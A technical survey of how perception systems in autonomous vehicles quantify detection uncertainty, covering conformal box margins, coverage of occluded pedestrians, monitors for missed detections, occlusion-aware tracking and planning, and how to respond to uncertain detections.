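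Timans and colleagues treat every object as a separate sample but keep all objects from the same image together, in either the calibration or the test data. Splitting them between the two would make coverage look better than it is. Objects within an image are still not independent, so an evaluator could instead pick one object at random from each image, or count each image as a single sample. Video needs more care because consecutive frames show the same people behind the same van. A change of weather or camera after calibration also breaks the assumption that calibration and test data are exchangeable.

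### Wider margins for harder objects

A fixed margin is wider than necessary for clear objects and too narrow for difficult ones. Scaled conformal prediction divides each error by the detector's predicted standard deviation before sorting, then multiplies the chosen score by the standard deviation predicted for each edge of a new box. If the chosen score is 1.8, an edge with a standard deviation of 4 pixels gets a margin of about 7 pixels, and one with a standard deviation of 20 pixels gets a margin of 36.

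The guarantee of average coverage holds no matter how bad the predicted standard deviations are. But the margin around a hidden person is wide only if the detector predicts a large standard deviation, and Kraus and Dietmayer found only a modest correlation between box variance and occlusion.

Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, compared fixed and scaled margins on three driving datasets. They used EfficientDet with predicted variance, trained on KITTI for the first dataset and on BDD100K for the other two. The third dataset, CODA, consists of unusual road scenes. To compare the margins, they measured the IoU between the widened box and the annotated one, which is higher when the margin is tighter. They did not report average widths.

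| Dataset | Coverage, fixed | Coverage, scaled | IoU, fixed | IoU, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD100K | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% |

Coverage is well below 90% because Ries and colleagues applied the 10% error limit to each edge separately. In the worst case, the four edges fail on different boxes, so the guarantee for a whole box is only 60%. Guaranteeing 90% would require either a 2.5% limit per edge (the Bonferroni correction) or a single score for the whole box, such as the largest edge error.

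Part of the gain in IoU may come from the slightly lower coverage of the scaled margins. But the interval score, which adds each interval's width to a penalty for values outside it, also improved by 18% on KITTI, 8% on BDD100K and 11% on CODA. A later test on KITTI, with a limit of 5% per edge, allows a cleaner comparison because both kinds of margin covered 88% of boxes. The IoU was 59.0% with fixed margins and 70.2% with scaled ones.

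Ries and colleagues present CODA as a test under changed conditions. Its scenes were new to the detector, but the researchers describe splitting the data 80/20 into calibration and evaluation sets, which suggests that the calibration boxes also came from CODA. If so, the test provides little evidence of how well a margin calibrated in one setting works in another.

Without conformal calibration, a detector's uncertainty intervals can fall far short of their intended coverage. On COCO, Timans and colleagues tested intervals meant to contain 90% of the annotated boxes. Those from an ensemble of five detectors contained only 21%, and those from a version of YOLOv3 that predicts variance contained 8%. Intervals with a fixed conformal margin contained 88%, but they were 55 pixels wide on average, compared with 12 for the ensemble.

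The margin can also be scaled by the size of the predicted box, which prevents small boxes from getting huge margins. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (discussed below) includes this option. Scaling works poorly for occluded objects when the detector outlines only the visible part. A 20% margin adds 20 pixels below a 100-pixel box around a whole person, but only 3 pixels below a 15-pixel box around the head, even though the feet may be 85 pixels further down.

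One wide box sometimes describes the uncertainty poorly. If the person behind a wall is either standing or sitting, the box's margin has to cover both possibilities. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) instead outputs several alternative outlines and counts the object as covered if at least one matches it closely enough. In its vehicle example, the target is for 90% of objects to have at least one outline with an IoU above 0.842. The sets often contain outlines of different sizes or shapes, which a planner could consider separately.

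### Guarantees for each class

A fixed margin calibrated on all objects together may work for cars but fail for pedestrians. Class-conditional conformal prediction avoids this by computing a separate margin for each class from that class's calibration objects. But at run time the detector may misclassify an object and so use the wrong margin.

The two-step method of Timans and colleagues handles this by first predicting a set of possible classes. Each calibration object's score is one minus the probability the detector gave its true class. The method uses these scores to set a probability threshold for each class, chosen so that 99% of pedestrians have "pedestrian" in their set, 99% of riders have "rider" in theirs, and so on. The second step widens the box by the largest margin of any class in the set. If a head above a car roof gets the set {pedestrian, rider}, and the margins are 14 pixels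 for pedestrians and 22 for riders, the box grows by 22 pixels.

The class-conditional threshold also helps with the unseen person behind the van, whose 90% "pedestrian" probability was only the base rate. If more than 1% of riders in the calibration data get a "rider" probability of 0.1 or less, the threshold for "rider" has to be 0.1 or lower. The unseen person's prediction set then includes both classes. But a person whose walking legs are clearly visible would get the same set if the probabilities were the same.

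Timans and colleagues multiply the two guarantees, which gives 0.99 × 0.9 = 89.1% for class and box together. This assumes that the two kinds of error are independent. Ries and colleagues object that occlusion makes both more likely on the same object, though they point out that this only makes the product more cautious. The assumption hardly matters with these figures, because error rates of 1% and 10% mean that at most 11% of objects can have either error, whether or not the errors are independent. Because occlusion makes both errors more likely, hidden objects probably account for many of the cases where class and box are both wrong.

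In tests on COCO, Cityscapes and BDD100K, the two-step method met its coverage targets for both class and box, and its class sets contained on average at most 4 of the 80 possible classes. Using only the most probable class missed the true class too often.

### Counting the missed objects

These guarantees cover only objects that the detector finds. Timans and colleagues match predicted and annotated boxes at an IoU of 0.5 and leave unmatched objects out of both the calibration and the coverage figure. If a detector matches 80 of 100 pedestrians and the widened boxes contain 90% of those, only 72 of the 100 are contained. The matching rule also excludes some people whose visible parts the detector located. For example, a perfect box around a visible head doesn't match the full-extent box, so the calculation omits one of the largest possible errors.

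In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), the predicted boxes completely contained only 10.6% of the detected signals before calibration. Adding a fixed margin raised this to 92.1%, and adding a margin proportional to box size raised it to 89.4%, against a target of 90%. The paper also warns that if the detector misses many signals, the share of all signals inside a box is still low.

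Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, therefore calibrate the confidence cut-off as well. They build on conformal risk control, which limits an average loss instead of a share of failures. If each of n calibration images has a loss L between 0 and 1, it chooses the smallest margin for which

(L₁ + … + Lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 is the worst possible loss on the next image. With 99 images and a limit of 10%, the losses can add up to at most 9. If each loss is either 0 or 1, this allows nine failures, which gives the 90th smallest score again.

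The method of Andéol and colleagues applies this rule in sequence. It first lowers the confidence cut-off until enough boxes remain, then uses those boxes to set the margin and the threshold for including a class. Since the same images determine both steps, it computes the margin with a slightly stricter cut-off than the one it applies to new images. They offer several losses:

- For the number of boxes, the stricter loss is 1 if an image has fewer boxes than annotated objects. The milder one is the shortfall as a share of the objects. With three boxes for four people, the losses are 1 and 0.25.
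- For location, the strictest loss is 1 if too few objects in the image lie completely inside their widened boxes. A milder one is the share of objects that stick out. The mildest is the average share of each object's area that sticks out, so a box that misses the lowest tenth of a person costs 0.1.
- For class, the loss is the share of objects whose true class is missing from the set.

The first kind of loss counts boxes without checking where they are. If the detector finds three of four people and mistakes a hydrant for the fourth, it still outputs four boxes, so the loss is zero. The missed person can still raise the location loss, because the method matches every annotated object to its nearest remaining box and checks whether the widened box contains the object.

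However, one box may cover several objects. For the two pedestrians who stand 12 pixels apart in the image, suppression leaves only the front person's box. With a 12-pixel margin, that box also contains the person behind, so both count as covered. That could be enough to keep a car out of the space they occupy. But if the person in front walks away, the box moves with them and the person behind is left without one.

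Andéol and colleagues tested the method on COCO, using 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. With DETR as the detector and a 2% limit on the stricter box-count loss, the measured loss was 1.9%. The system kept about 26 boxes per image, far more than the number of objects in most COCO images. With the milder loss, it kept about 19. The method doesn't limit false positives, so it can reach its target by reporting many boxes that contain no object.

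With limits of 5% each for location and class, the results depended heavily on how the method decided which box was nearest:

| Matching rule | Growth of box sides | Classes per set |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between boxes | 1.06 times | 44.3 |
| Probability of the true class | 15.2 times | 1.04 |
| Mixture of the two | 1.40 times | 8.7 |

These are the best results for each rule, and all three rules stay within the limits or very close to them. Only the mixture avoids an absurd result in one column, and nearly nine possible classes per box is still a lot for a planner to consider. The results also depend on the detector. With a total limit of 20%, YOLOv8 kept fewer boxes per image than DETR (15 versus 24), but the sides of YOLOv8's boxes had to grow by a factor of 2.6, while DETR's hardly grew.

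Counting each image as one sample, as Andéol and colleagues do, avoids the problem of related objects within an image. But it can make hidden people count for little in the loss. In an image with one hidden and nine visible pedestrians, missing the hidden one completely adds at most 0.1 to the image's loss under the milder location losses.

Bao and colleagues calibrate the set of permitted actions instead of the box, so that with 90% probability every action in the set is safe. This allows more actions than a method that first has to cover the object, because steering past an object is still safe if its annotated box sticks out of the margin on the side away from the car's path. But the 90% is again an average over situations.

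### When the average hides a failure

Suppose a system detects 1,000 objects, of which 900 are visible and 100 are hidden, and widens every predicted box by a fixed margin of 12 pixels. The widened box contains the true one for 864 visible objects (96%) and 36 hidden ones (36%). Overall coverage is exactly 90%, which meets the 90% guarantee even though the widened box fails to contain the true one for nearly two thirds of the hidden objects.

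A driver needs conditional coverage, meaning 90% coverage for this pedestrian in this image. Andéol and colleagues cite a proof that no method can guarantee this without further assumptions. A method can guarantee coverage for each of a few groups if every group has its own calibration data.

Timans and colleagues found a gap of this kind between objects of different sizes. The table shows the percentage of boxes covered on BDD100K, where "small" means an area of up to 32 by 32 pixels and "large" means more than 96 by 96. Widths are in pixels.

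| Margin | All | Small | Medium | Large | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 91.3 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 76.6 | 51.5 |
| Scaled by ensemble spread | 90.8 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 63.7 |
| Learned lower and upper limits | 90.9 | 97.8 | 94.5 | 80.0 | 51.8 |

All three methods meet the 90% target overall. But with a fixed margin, almost a quarter of the large objects extend beyond it, and in traffic these are often the nearest ones. Scaling the margin by the ensemble's spread made coverage much more even across object sizes but widened the intervals. The method doesn't guarantee this improvement, which depends on the ensemble's predictions varying more for large objects. An ensemble's predictions tend to be similar for a familiar kind of hidden pedestrian, so the same scaling may improve coverage less for occluded objects.

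### Separate margins by occlusion

The direct remedy is to calibrate visible and hidden objects separately. In the invented example, the margin might then be 9 pixels for visible objects and 40 for hidden ones, with 90% coverage in both groups. The wide margin shows a planner how much space the person could occupy, although it adds no information about where the feet are.

At run time, the car has to estimate how hidden each object is, for example from the share of its box that a nearer detection covers or from the depth mismatch in *Occlusion for Free*. If the system sorts calibration objects by the same estimate, the guarantee holds for each estimated group, but not necessarily for the objects that are really hidden.

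Suppose the estimate sorts all 900 visible objects correctly but puts 30 of the 100 hidden ones in the visible group. With 90% coverage in each group, the margins cover 63 of the 70 hidden objects sorted correctly and 837 of the 930 objects in the visible group. All 837 could be visible ones, so coverage of the hidden objects could be as low as 63%, which is better than 36% but still far from 90%.

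The two-step idea of Timans and colleagues suggests a way around this. The system could first predict a set of possible occlusion grades, instead of possible classes, that contains the true grade 99% of the time for objects of each grade. It would then use the largest margin for any grade in the set. By the same addition of error rates as before, coverage would be at least 89% for detected objects of every grade. Objects whose grade is unclear would get the wide margin even if they were fully visible.

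Each grade also needs enough calibration objects. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 per group, but their whole KITTI experiment had 1,589 predictions. Heavily hidden people are the hardest group to fill because they are rare in the data and often missed. The margin for them also covers only the annotator's guess of where their feet are, which may be wrong.

A narrow literature search found no study that reports coverage for each occlusion level, which is only weak evidence that none exists. Timans and colleagues break down their results by class and size, and Ries and colleagues break down theirs by dataset. KITTI and BDD100K include occlusion labels, so anyone with the predictions from these experiments could calculate coverage for each occlusion level without training a new detector.

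## How can a system notice an object it failed to detect?

Margins, variances and calibrated scores are attached to the boxes a detector outputs, so they can't flag an object that has no box. If a detector misses a pedestrian between two parked vans, it outputs no box there, just as it would for an empty gap. The risk control method of Andéol and colleagues limits how many objects a detector misses on average, but doesn't identify which images contain the missed ones.

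How a system can notice a missed pedestrian depends on whether any part of the person is visible. If a shoulder and an arm are visible, another program might pick up the evidence that the detector failed to use. If a van hides the whole person, the system has to rely on earlier frames, or at least record that the area behind the van is hidden.

### Judging the whole image

A monitor can estimate whether the detector missed anything in an image without finding the missing object. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built one that checks for missed people in COCO photographs. It compares the internal features of the detector, YOLOv8, with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from unlabelled images. An added network turns each set of features into a vector of 64 numbers, and the monitor computes the cosine of the angle between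 the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The monitor rejects an image if the cosine is below a threshold (0.843 in the main test).

To get training labels, Zimmermann and colleagues ran YOLOv8 on annotated images. They labelled an image unsafe if the detector failed to match even one person with an IoU of at least 0.5, and safe otherwise. Training makes the two lists more similar for safe images and less similar for unsafe ones. The label covers every kind of miss, so the results don't show how well the monitor detects misses caused by occlusion.

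YOLOv8 alone found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 test images. In the images that the monitor accepted, YOLOv8 found 84.5%. The rate was higher because the monitor set aside images in which YOLOv8 had missed many people, not because YOLOv8 found more people. YOLOv8 still missed 15.5% of the people in the accepted images.

Zimmermann and colleagues don't report how many images the monitor rejects. They chose its threshold to give a "false positive rate" of 5%. They also call this a false-alarm rate, so it should be the share of safe images that the monitor wrongly rejects. Their average recall of 90.4% over all false positive rates confirms this. If the rate counted unsafe images that the monitor accepted, recall would fall as the rate rose, and the average could be at most about 85%. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls the share of safe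 cases wrongly rejected the availability cost.

The monitor therefore rejects about 5% of safe images plus an unknown share of unsafe ones. Based on the recall figures, accepted images can contain at most 0.643 / 0.845 = 76% of all people, so rejected images contain at least 24%. That minimum assumes the detector missed everyone in the rejected images. If it found half of them, those images would contain 59% of all people. Setting aside that many is acceptable when sorting photographs for review, but not when driving, because a car still has to act when an image is rejected.

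A monitor could do well just by recognizing crowded images, because a detector is more likely to miss someone when more people are present. If it finds each person with a probability of 64.3%, independently of the others, it misses at least one person in 36% of images with one person and in 99% of images with ten. The tests don't rule this out, because the comparison methods didn't include a simple count of people.

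Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the monitor on COCO-O, which contains drawings, paintings, tattoos and other unusual images, and photographs taken in rain, snow or fog. With the same threshold, average recall on the images the monitor accepted was 34.2%, compared with 29.1% for the detector alone. With the monitor, recall ranged from 11.9% for tattoos to 71.4% for bad weather, where the detector alone reached 66.1%. In their conclusion, they claim 85% recall on new kinds of image, which these results contradict.

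The monitor still ranked COCO-O images fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.803, compared with 0.929 on ordinary COCO. A stricter threshold would probably have helped, but choosing one requires labelled images from the new conditions.

Looking for unfamiliar images is a poor substitute for this training. Three methods that flag images with unusual detector features reached only 65.1% to 65.5% recall on ordinary COCO, barely better than no monitor. The detector evidently misses many people in images that look familiar, as we would expect if ordinary occlusion is a common cause.

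### Monitoring a lidar detector over time

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a lidar detector over several frames, since occlusion often builds up gradually. Their monitor reduces the detector's internal features to a few statistics per frame, such as the mean and maximum, and feeds the statistics from the last four frames to a small network. They labelled a frame as an error if the detector missed any road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. A prediction more than 3 metres from the object counted as a miss.

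On nuScenes, a dataset of city drives, using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704, which is still weak. The table shows what this performance means in practice for the 6,019 test frames, 918 of which contained a missed object. The counts were calculated from the published rates.

| Share of errors caught | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
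|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | 1,219 | 27% |
| 80% | 734 | 2,561 | 22% |
| 90% | 826 | 3,275 | 20% |
| 95% | 872 | 3,872 | 18% |

Random alarms would be correct 15% of the time. A car that braked for every alarm at the strictest of these settings would brake in nearly four out of five frames. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor only as one signal among several. The monitor also doesn't locate the missed object, so a planner couldn't tell which side of the road to avoid.

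The best results came from early and middle layers of the detector. This agrees with *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026), which argues that early layers of camera detectors keep the fine detail needed for small or occluded objects. *LFA* also reports that a monitor combining several layers outperformed single-layer monitors on KITTI and BDD100K.

### Predicting misses from the detector's uncertainty

Treating a low top score from the detector as a warning of a missed object needs no extra computation, but in the nuScenes test it gave an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than chance. The top score usually belongs to the clearest object in view, so it provides very little information about a pedestrian behind it. Yatbaz and colleagues think the AUROC was so low because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and so are more likely to contain at least one with a very high score.

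A predictor can use uncertainty less crudely. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses detector uncertainty to predict missed objects. Another example is Park and colleagues' image-level measure, which compares the scores of retained and discarded predictions.

Such methods are most likely to work when the detector produced a candidate box for the object but discarded it for its low score or removed it during non-maximum suppression. They probably help little when the network classified a person as background, a case in which Kraus and Dietmayer found very low uncertainty.

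### Comparing detectors and sensors

A second detector may find what the first one missed. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) use a monitor to compare the objects reported by a camera detector and a lidar detector, but only inside a "safe zone" around the car. The zone's size depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. The monitor raises a flag if the two detectors' results for an object differ in class, distance or size by more than set limits.

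One demonstration compared the outputs of a camera detector and a lidar detector on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park, using a box with a picture of a car on it. The camera detector reported a truck, while the lidar detector reported no vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the mismatch triggered an emergency stop. A pedestrian detected by only one detector should trigger the same response. But the demonstration did not measure rates of misses or false alarms. A mismatch between two detectors also doesn't show which one is right. The full design calls for a majority vote, which needs at least three detectors.

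Aslam and colleagues' design also includes a fallback that doesn't depend on training. It groups nearby lidar points and fits simple shapes to them, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian. This could help detect a half-hidden person whom a trained detector misses, although a cylinder may not fit well if only a head and one shoulder are visible. They haven't yet tested the switch to this fallback.

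Cross-checking fails when the same obstacle blocks every sensor, because both detectors then report nothing and their outputs match. The outputs of the five detectors in the stop-sign test also matched when all of them missed the sign. Aslam and colleagues used forward-facing sensors on one car and did not test a shared obstruction.

Spreading sensors across the car helps only a little. Suppose the edge of a van is 10 metres ahead and a pedestrian stands 2 metres beyond it. Moving a sensor 1 metre to the side shifts the line of sight past that edge by 1 × 2/10 = 0.2 metres at the pedestrian's distance. That might reveal an arm, but not someone standing half a metre further into the hidden area. A camera on the roadside or on another car could see much more. Aslam and colleagues mention a system that uses such sensors and regard it as extra protection when the data is available.

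### Remembering an object that has disappeared

If the detector found the pedestrian before the van hid them, a tracker can keep them in the car's picture of the scene. A tracker links detections from one frame to the next and predicts each object's movement. Many trackers also keep a probability r that the object exists. After a frame without a matching detection, Bayes' rule lowers it to

r′ = r(1 − p) / (1 − rp)

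where p is the probability that the detector would have found the object if it were there. Suppose r starts at 0.9 and p is 0.529. After three empty frames, r is 0.48, so a tracker that reports objects with r above 0.5 drops the pedestrian. In a video with 30 frames per second, that takes a tenth of a second. But if the pedestrian is behind someone else and p is really 0.05, three empty frames are weak evidence of absence. With that value, r is still 0.89 after three frames and takes 43 frames, or 1.4 seconds, to fall below 0.5. These figures leave out the chance that the pedestrian walks out of the scene.

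Krejčí, Kost and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection*, calculate the detection probability p separately for each pedestrian. They first work out what fraction of the person's box is free of overlap with the boxes of people in front, then convert that fraction into p using a curve fitted to annotated videos. Because the positions of the other people, and whether they all exist, are uncertain, the tracker averages p over the possibilities. An earlier approach treated the single best estimate of everyone's position as certain.

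They compared this with the same tracker using a constant p of 0.529, on three street videos from the MOT17 dataset. A person missed in ten frames counts ten times:

| Video | Missed, constant p | Missed, expected p | False reports, constant p | False reports, expected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOT17-02 | 12,830 | 11,261 | 493 | 914 |
| MOT17-04 | 22,158 | 20,754 | 1,398 | 1,569 |
| MOT17-09 | 2,270 | 1,822 | 43 | 69 |

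Across the three videos, the tracker recovered 3,421 missed people but added 618 false reports. False reports are expected because a pedestrian may stop or turn behind the obstacle while the tracker keeps moving their estimated position forward.

Some of the improvement came from matching visible people more often, rather than from remembering hidden ones. A clearly visible pedestrian gets a p above 0.529, which makes the tracker more likely to match them to a detection. Krejčí and colleagues weighted each missed person by how much of them was visible, and by that measure about three quarters of the reduction in misses on MOT17-04 came from visibility rather than occlusion.

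FastTracker, which also recognizes people by their appearance, did far better, missing 1,406, 284 and 152 people in the three videos. Krejčí and colleagues object that such trackers usually can't give reliable estimates of their own errors, which a safety case may require. The objection is fair, but it doesn't seem to outweigh such a large gap. Their own tracker also ran at only 1.3 to 2.2 frames per second on a laptop.

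The calculation counts only other tracked people as obstacles, so the tracker's confidence that a person is present would still drop quickly if that person walked behind an untracked pillar. No tracker can follow a pedestrian who was already hidden behind a van when the car turned into the street.

### Mapping the space that no sensor can see

If the car has never seen a person, the system can only represent where they might be. An occupancy grid does this by dividing the ground into cells, for example 20 centimetres wide. For each lidar beam, the software marks the cells between the sensor and the reflecting surface as free, the cell containing the surface as occupied, and the cells behind it as unseen. A list of detections can't distinguish free cells from unseen ones, since neither contains a bounding box.

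Unseen areas grow quickly with distance. A van 2 metres wide, with its rear 10 metres ahead, hides a strip about 4 metres wide at 20 metres. The map can also help with partly visible objects. If lidar points mark a cell as occupied but no detection covers it, something is there that the detector didn't report, though it may only be a bush.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) uses reachability analysis to track where hidden road users could be. In outline, the method starts with every position the sensors don't cover, expands this region at each step by the distance a road user could travel, and then removes whatever the sensors now show to be empty. For pedestrians with a top speed of 2 metres per second, the region grows by 1 metre in half a second. If the sensors showed a moment ago that a gap between two vans was empty, and nobody could have reached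 it since, the gap still counts as clear after it disappears from view.

Some planners instead scatter many imaginary road users, called particles, through the unseen space and simulate their movements. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes both approaches and notes that particles take a lot of computation at busy junctions. Particles can show which hidden movements are likely, but a finite sample may leave out a dangerous one. A reachable region contains every movement within the assumed limits, however unlikely, so using it can make a car very cautious.

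### Planning for someone who may not be there

The planner has to treat the unseen region as a possible road user before anyone appears. Suppose a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked van at 2 metres per second, and the car's path begins 1 metre from the van. The pedestrian reaches the path in half a second. A car at 30 km/h covers 4.2 metres in that time. Braking hard at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 4.3 metres to stop, even if it starts braking immediately. If the car is less than 4.3 metres from the pedestrian's path when the pedestrian appears, it cannot stop before reaching that path.

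Nyberg and colleagues reduce the caution needed around possible hidden road users by planning for what the car will see later. Their planner builds a tree of possible futures, including some in which the next view shows nobody. The car can therefore keep going as long as it could still stop if someone appeared. They prove that, under their assumptions, the planner avoids collisions with hidden road users, and they demonstrate it in one simulated scene.

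*OcclusionCBF* (2026) adds similar protection through a filter that corrects any planner's commands. In a test with wheeled robots at a blind crossing, a version that did not account for hidden space reacted too late and collided, while the filter steered the robot away before the other robot came into view. The guarantee covers only movements the system predicted as possible, so it does not cover a cyclist faster than the assumed top speed.

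*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, reports less favourable results. It inserted hidden road users into recorded drives from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested three versions of a simple planner. The basic version reacted only to visible traffic, another drove more slowly, and a third assumed there were virtual road users in hidden space. The table covers 145 tests in which a search through up to 1,316 manoeuvres found no safe one once the hidden road user had appeared, but did find one when the road user was visible earlier. The distance is how far the car typically travelled in four seconds with the hidden road user removed.

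| Planner | Collisions, pedestrian | Distance | Collisions, cyclist | Distance | Collisions, vehicle | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100% | 40.9 m | 100% | 42.8 m | 100% | 62.7 m |
| Slower | 11.6% | 23.9 m | 21.2% | 24.1 m | 11.1% | 36.7 m |
| Virtual road users | 23.7% | 17.1 m | 32.6% | 20.8 m | 16.0% | 49.3 m |

The basic planner's 100% result is expected, given how Ma and colleagues chose the tests. For pedestrians and cyclists, assuming virtual road users led to more collisions and less distance covered than driving slowly. For vehicles, it led to somewhat more collisions but a third more distance. Assuming hidden road users is clearly better than ignoring them, but this version doesn't justify its complexity where pedestrians are the main concern.

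*Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) uses 100 Waymo scenarios to test a method that predicts a graded map of risk. A rival planner got a better risk score, which the paper attributes to that planner's cautious speed, since the score heavily penalizes driving fast in risky areas. The paper's own method did better on time to collision.

The low collision rates in the *OnCue* tests are partly due to timing. Some hidden road users moved on a fixed schedule, so a slow car could arrive after they had crossed. Others started only when the car reached a certain position and speed, which a slow car might never do. Ma and colleagues didn't count runs as successes if the car arrived late or never triggered the road user. With virtual road users, the planner succeeded in 9.9% of the pedestrian tests and collided in 23.7%. In most of the remaining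 two thirds, the car probably never encountered the pedestrian at the intended moment.

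## What should a system do when a detection is flagged as uncertain?

A flagged detection gives the planner a box, a label, and a warning that the box or the label may be wrong. That is more information than the planner has when a car slows beside a parked van in case the van hides someone, because then there is no detection. The system can respond to a flagged detection in five ways, or combine several of them.

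| Response | When it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the detection | The box is a reflection, a shadow or a duplicate | A missed object if the box was real |
| Keep it with a wider margin | Something is there, but its edges are uncertain | Space, so narrow gaps become impassable |
| Slow down | A shorter stopping distance or more time to look would help | Delay, and a risk of being hit from behind if the braking is hard |
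| Look again from another position or with another sensor | The new view avoids the obstacle | Time, and extra movement for a robot |
| Hand over to a person | The person sees more and has time to act | Seconds that a moving car may not have |

Slowing down can cause long delays. In the *OnCue* pedestrian tests, the slower planner had far fewer collisions than the basic one but covered about 40% less distance.

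### When to brake

Let p be the probability that a person is in the car's path, M the cost of not braking for a real person, and F the cost of braking for nobody. Driving on has an expected cost of p × M, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The car should brake when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as p > F / (M + F). If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/100, or 0.01. A possible person with a probability of 0.05 is well above it. Driving on would cost 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 false alarms on average, while braking would cost 0.95.

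Detectors commonly discard anything that scores below about 0.3. If the scores were calibrated, a cut-off of 0.25 would be right only if a miss were three times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.5 only if the two were equally bad. This filtering suits benchmarks, but a planner that receives only the filtered output gets no information about an object scored at 0.05. Kängsepp and Kull (2022), in *Calibrated Perception Uncertainty Across Objects and Regions in Bird's-Eye-View*, point out that limited computing power always leaves some low-probability objects off the list of detections. They call ignoring these objects hazardous, for example when driving in fog.

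A low threshold has its own cost. When p is only just above 0.01, about 99 of every 100 brakings are for nobody. A gentler response reduces this cost. Suppose that slowing down costs a tenth of a false alarm whether or not anyone is there, and prevents 80% of the harm if someone is. These are the expected costs, with one false alarm as the unit:

| Probability of a person | Drive on | Slow down | Brake hard |
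|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 1.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 4.95 | 1.09 | 0.95 |

With these invented costs, slowing down is best for probabilities between about 0.0013 and 0.043. Having this option raises the threshold for hard braking from 0.01 to 0.043, but it also lowers the probability at which the car should first respond from 0.01 to about 0.0013.

The rule requires a calibrated probability, and a raw score of 0.05 may not mean a 5% chance that the detection is real. Calibration tests usually leave out scores this low. Including them takes a lot of data, because among 100 detections that each have a 1% chance of being real, there is a 37% chance that none is. Kängsepp and Kull calibrated their probabilities with isotonic regression and set a floor of one divided by the number of validation examples, because the method can't reliably estimate anything smaller.

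Applying the threshold to one box at a time can also go wrong. Ten candidates in the car's path, each with a probability of 0.009, would all fall below 0.01. If they are independent, the probability that at least one is real is 0.086, far above the threshold. If they are ten boxes on the same visible piece of a coat, it may be no more than 0.009. The planner therefore needs the probability that anyone is in its path, which a list of separate scores doesn't provide.

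### Presence and position

Kängsepp and Kull propose that the perception system report several uncertainties separately. For each object it lists, the system should report the probability that the object exists and the distributions of its position, shape and future path. For each stretch of road ahead, the system should report the probability that the stretch contains an object it has not listed.

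A planner would use uncertainty about an object's position and shape to decide how much room to leave. Kängsepp and Kull note that an uncertain shape may mean the object is occluded. The probability of an undetected object helps set a safe speed. The probability that a detection is real matters most when no path avoids every box, because the planner must then identify the box most likely to be a false detection.

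A planner can allow for uncertainty about an object's position by leaving more clearance, but it can't handle uncertainty about whether a person is there by scaling the clearance to the probability. Suppose a cyclist is certainly waiting behind a van, and the front wheel sticks out into the lane by an unknown amount, up to a metre. The car should leave an extra metre of clearance, and needn't stop if the lane is wide enough. Now suppose a box a metre wide has a 5% chance of being a person. Leaving 5% of the usual clearance would make no sense, because a person who is there takes up the whole metre. The planner has to slow down, avoid the whole box, or accept the risk of a collision.

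Kängsepp and Kull obtained these probabilities from FIERY, a network that turns camera images into an overhead map with half-metre cells and estimates the chance that each cell is occupied. They trained it on pedestrians and found that its raw probabilities were not calibrated. Their experiments didn't test driving, so the benefit to a planner is reasonable to expect but untested.

### Margins that shrink with confidence

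A designer might widen the margin around an object when its confidence score is low and narrow it when the score is high. Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, collected data that show why this is dangerous. They worked with a four-legged robot that had a camera and a small robot car that had none. A vision-language model labelled the objects in the camera images and gave each a confidence. The last column below applies an invented rule, a margin of 1 metre multiplied by one minus the confidence, to their averages:

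| Object | Mean confidence | Mean distance | Margin under the invented rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.870 | 0.91 m | 13 cm |
| Chair | 0.842 | 3.19 m | 16 cm |
| Cabinet | 0.613 | 1.00 m | 39 cm |

People were the nearest objects and the most important to avoid, yet they would have had the smallest margin. This is likely to happen elsewhere too, because a person close to the camera is large in the image and easy to recognize. The confidence score applies only to the label and doesn't account for how much harm a collision would do. A low score can still be a good reason to widen a margin, for example around a half-hidden person, but a high score shouldn't reduce the margin below a minimum set by the kind of object, its distance and the robot's speed.

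Dwedar and colleagues add up five distances: the robot's size, the error in its estimated position, an allowance for perception errors, the distance it can travel before a command takes effect, and a fixed reserve. Only the perception allowance shrinks as confidence rises. For 89 detections without a usable confidence, they kept the object and assumed maximum uncertainty. Discarding them would have removed real obstacles from the robots' map.

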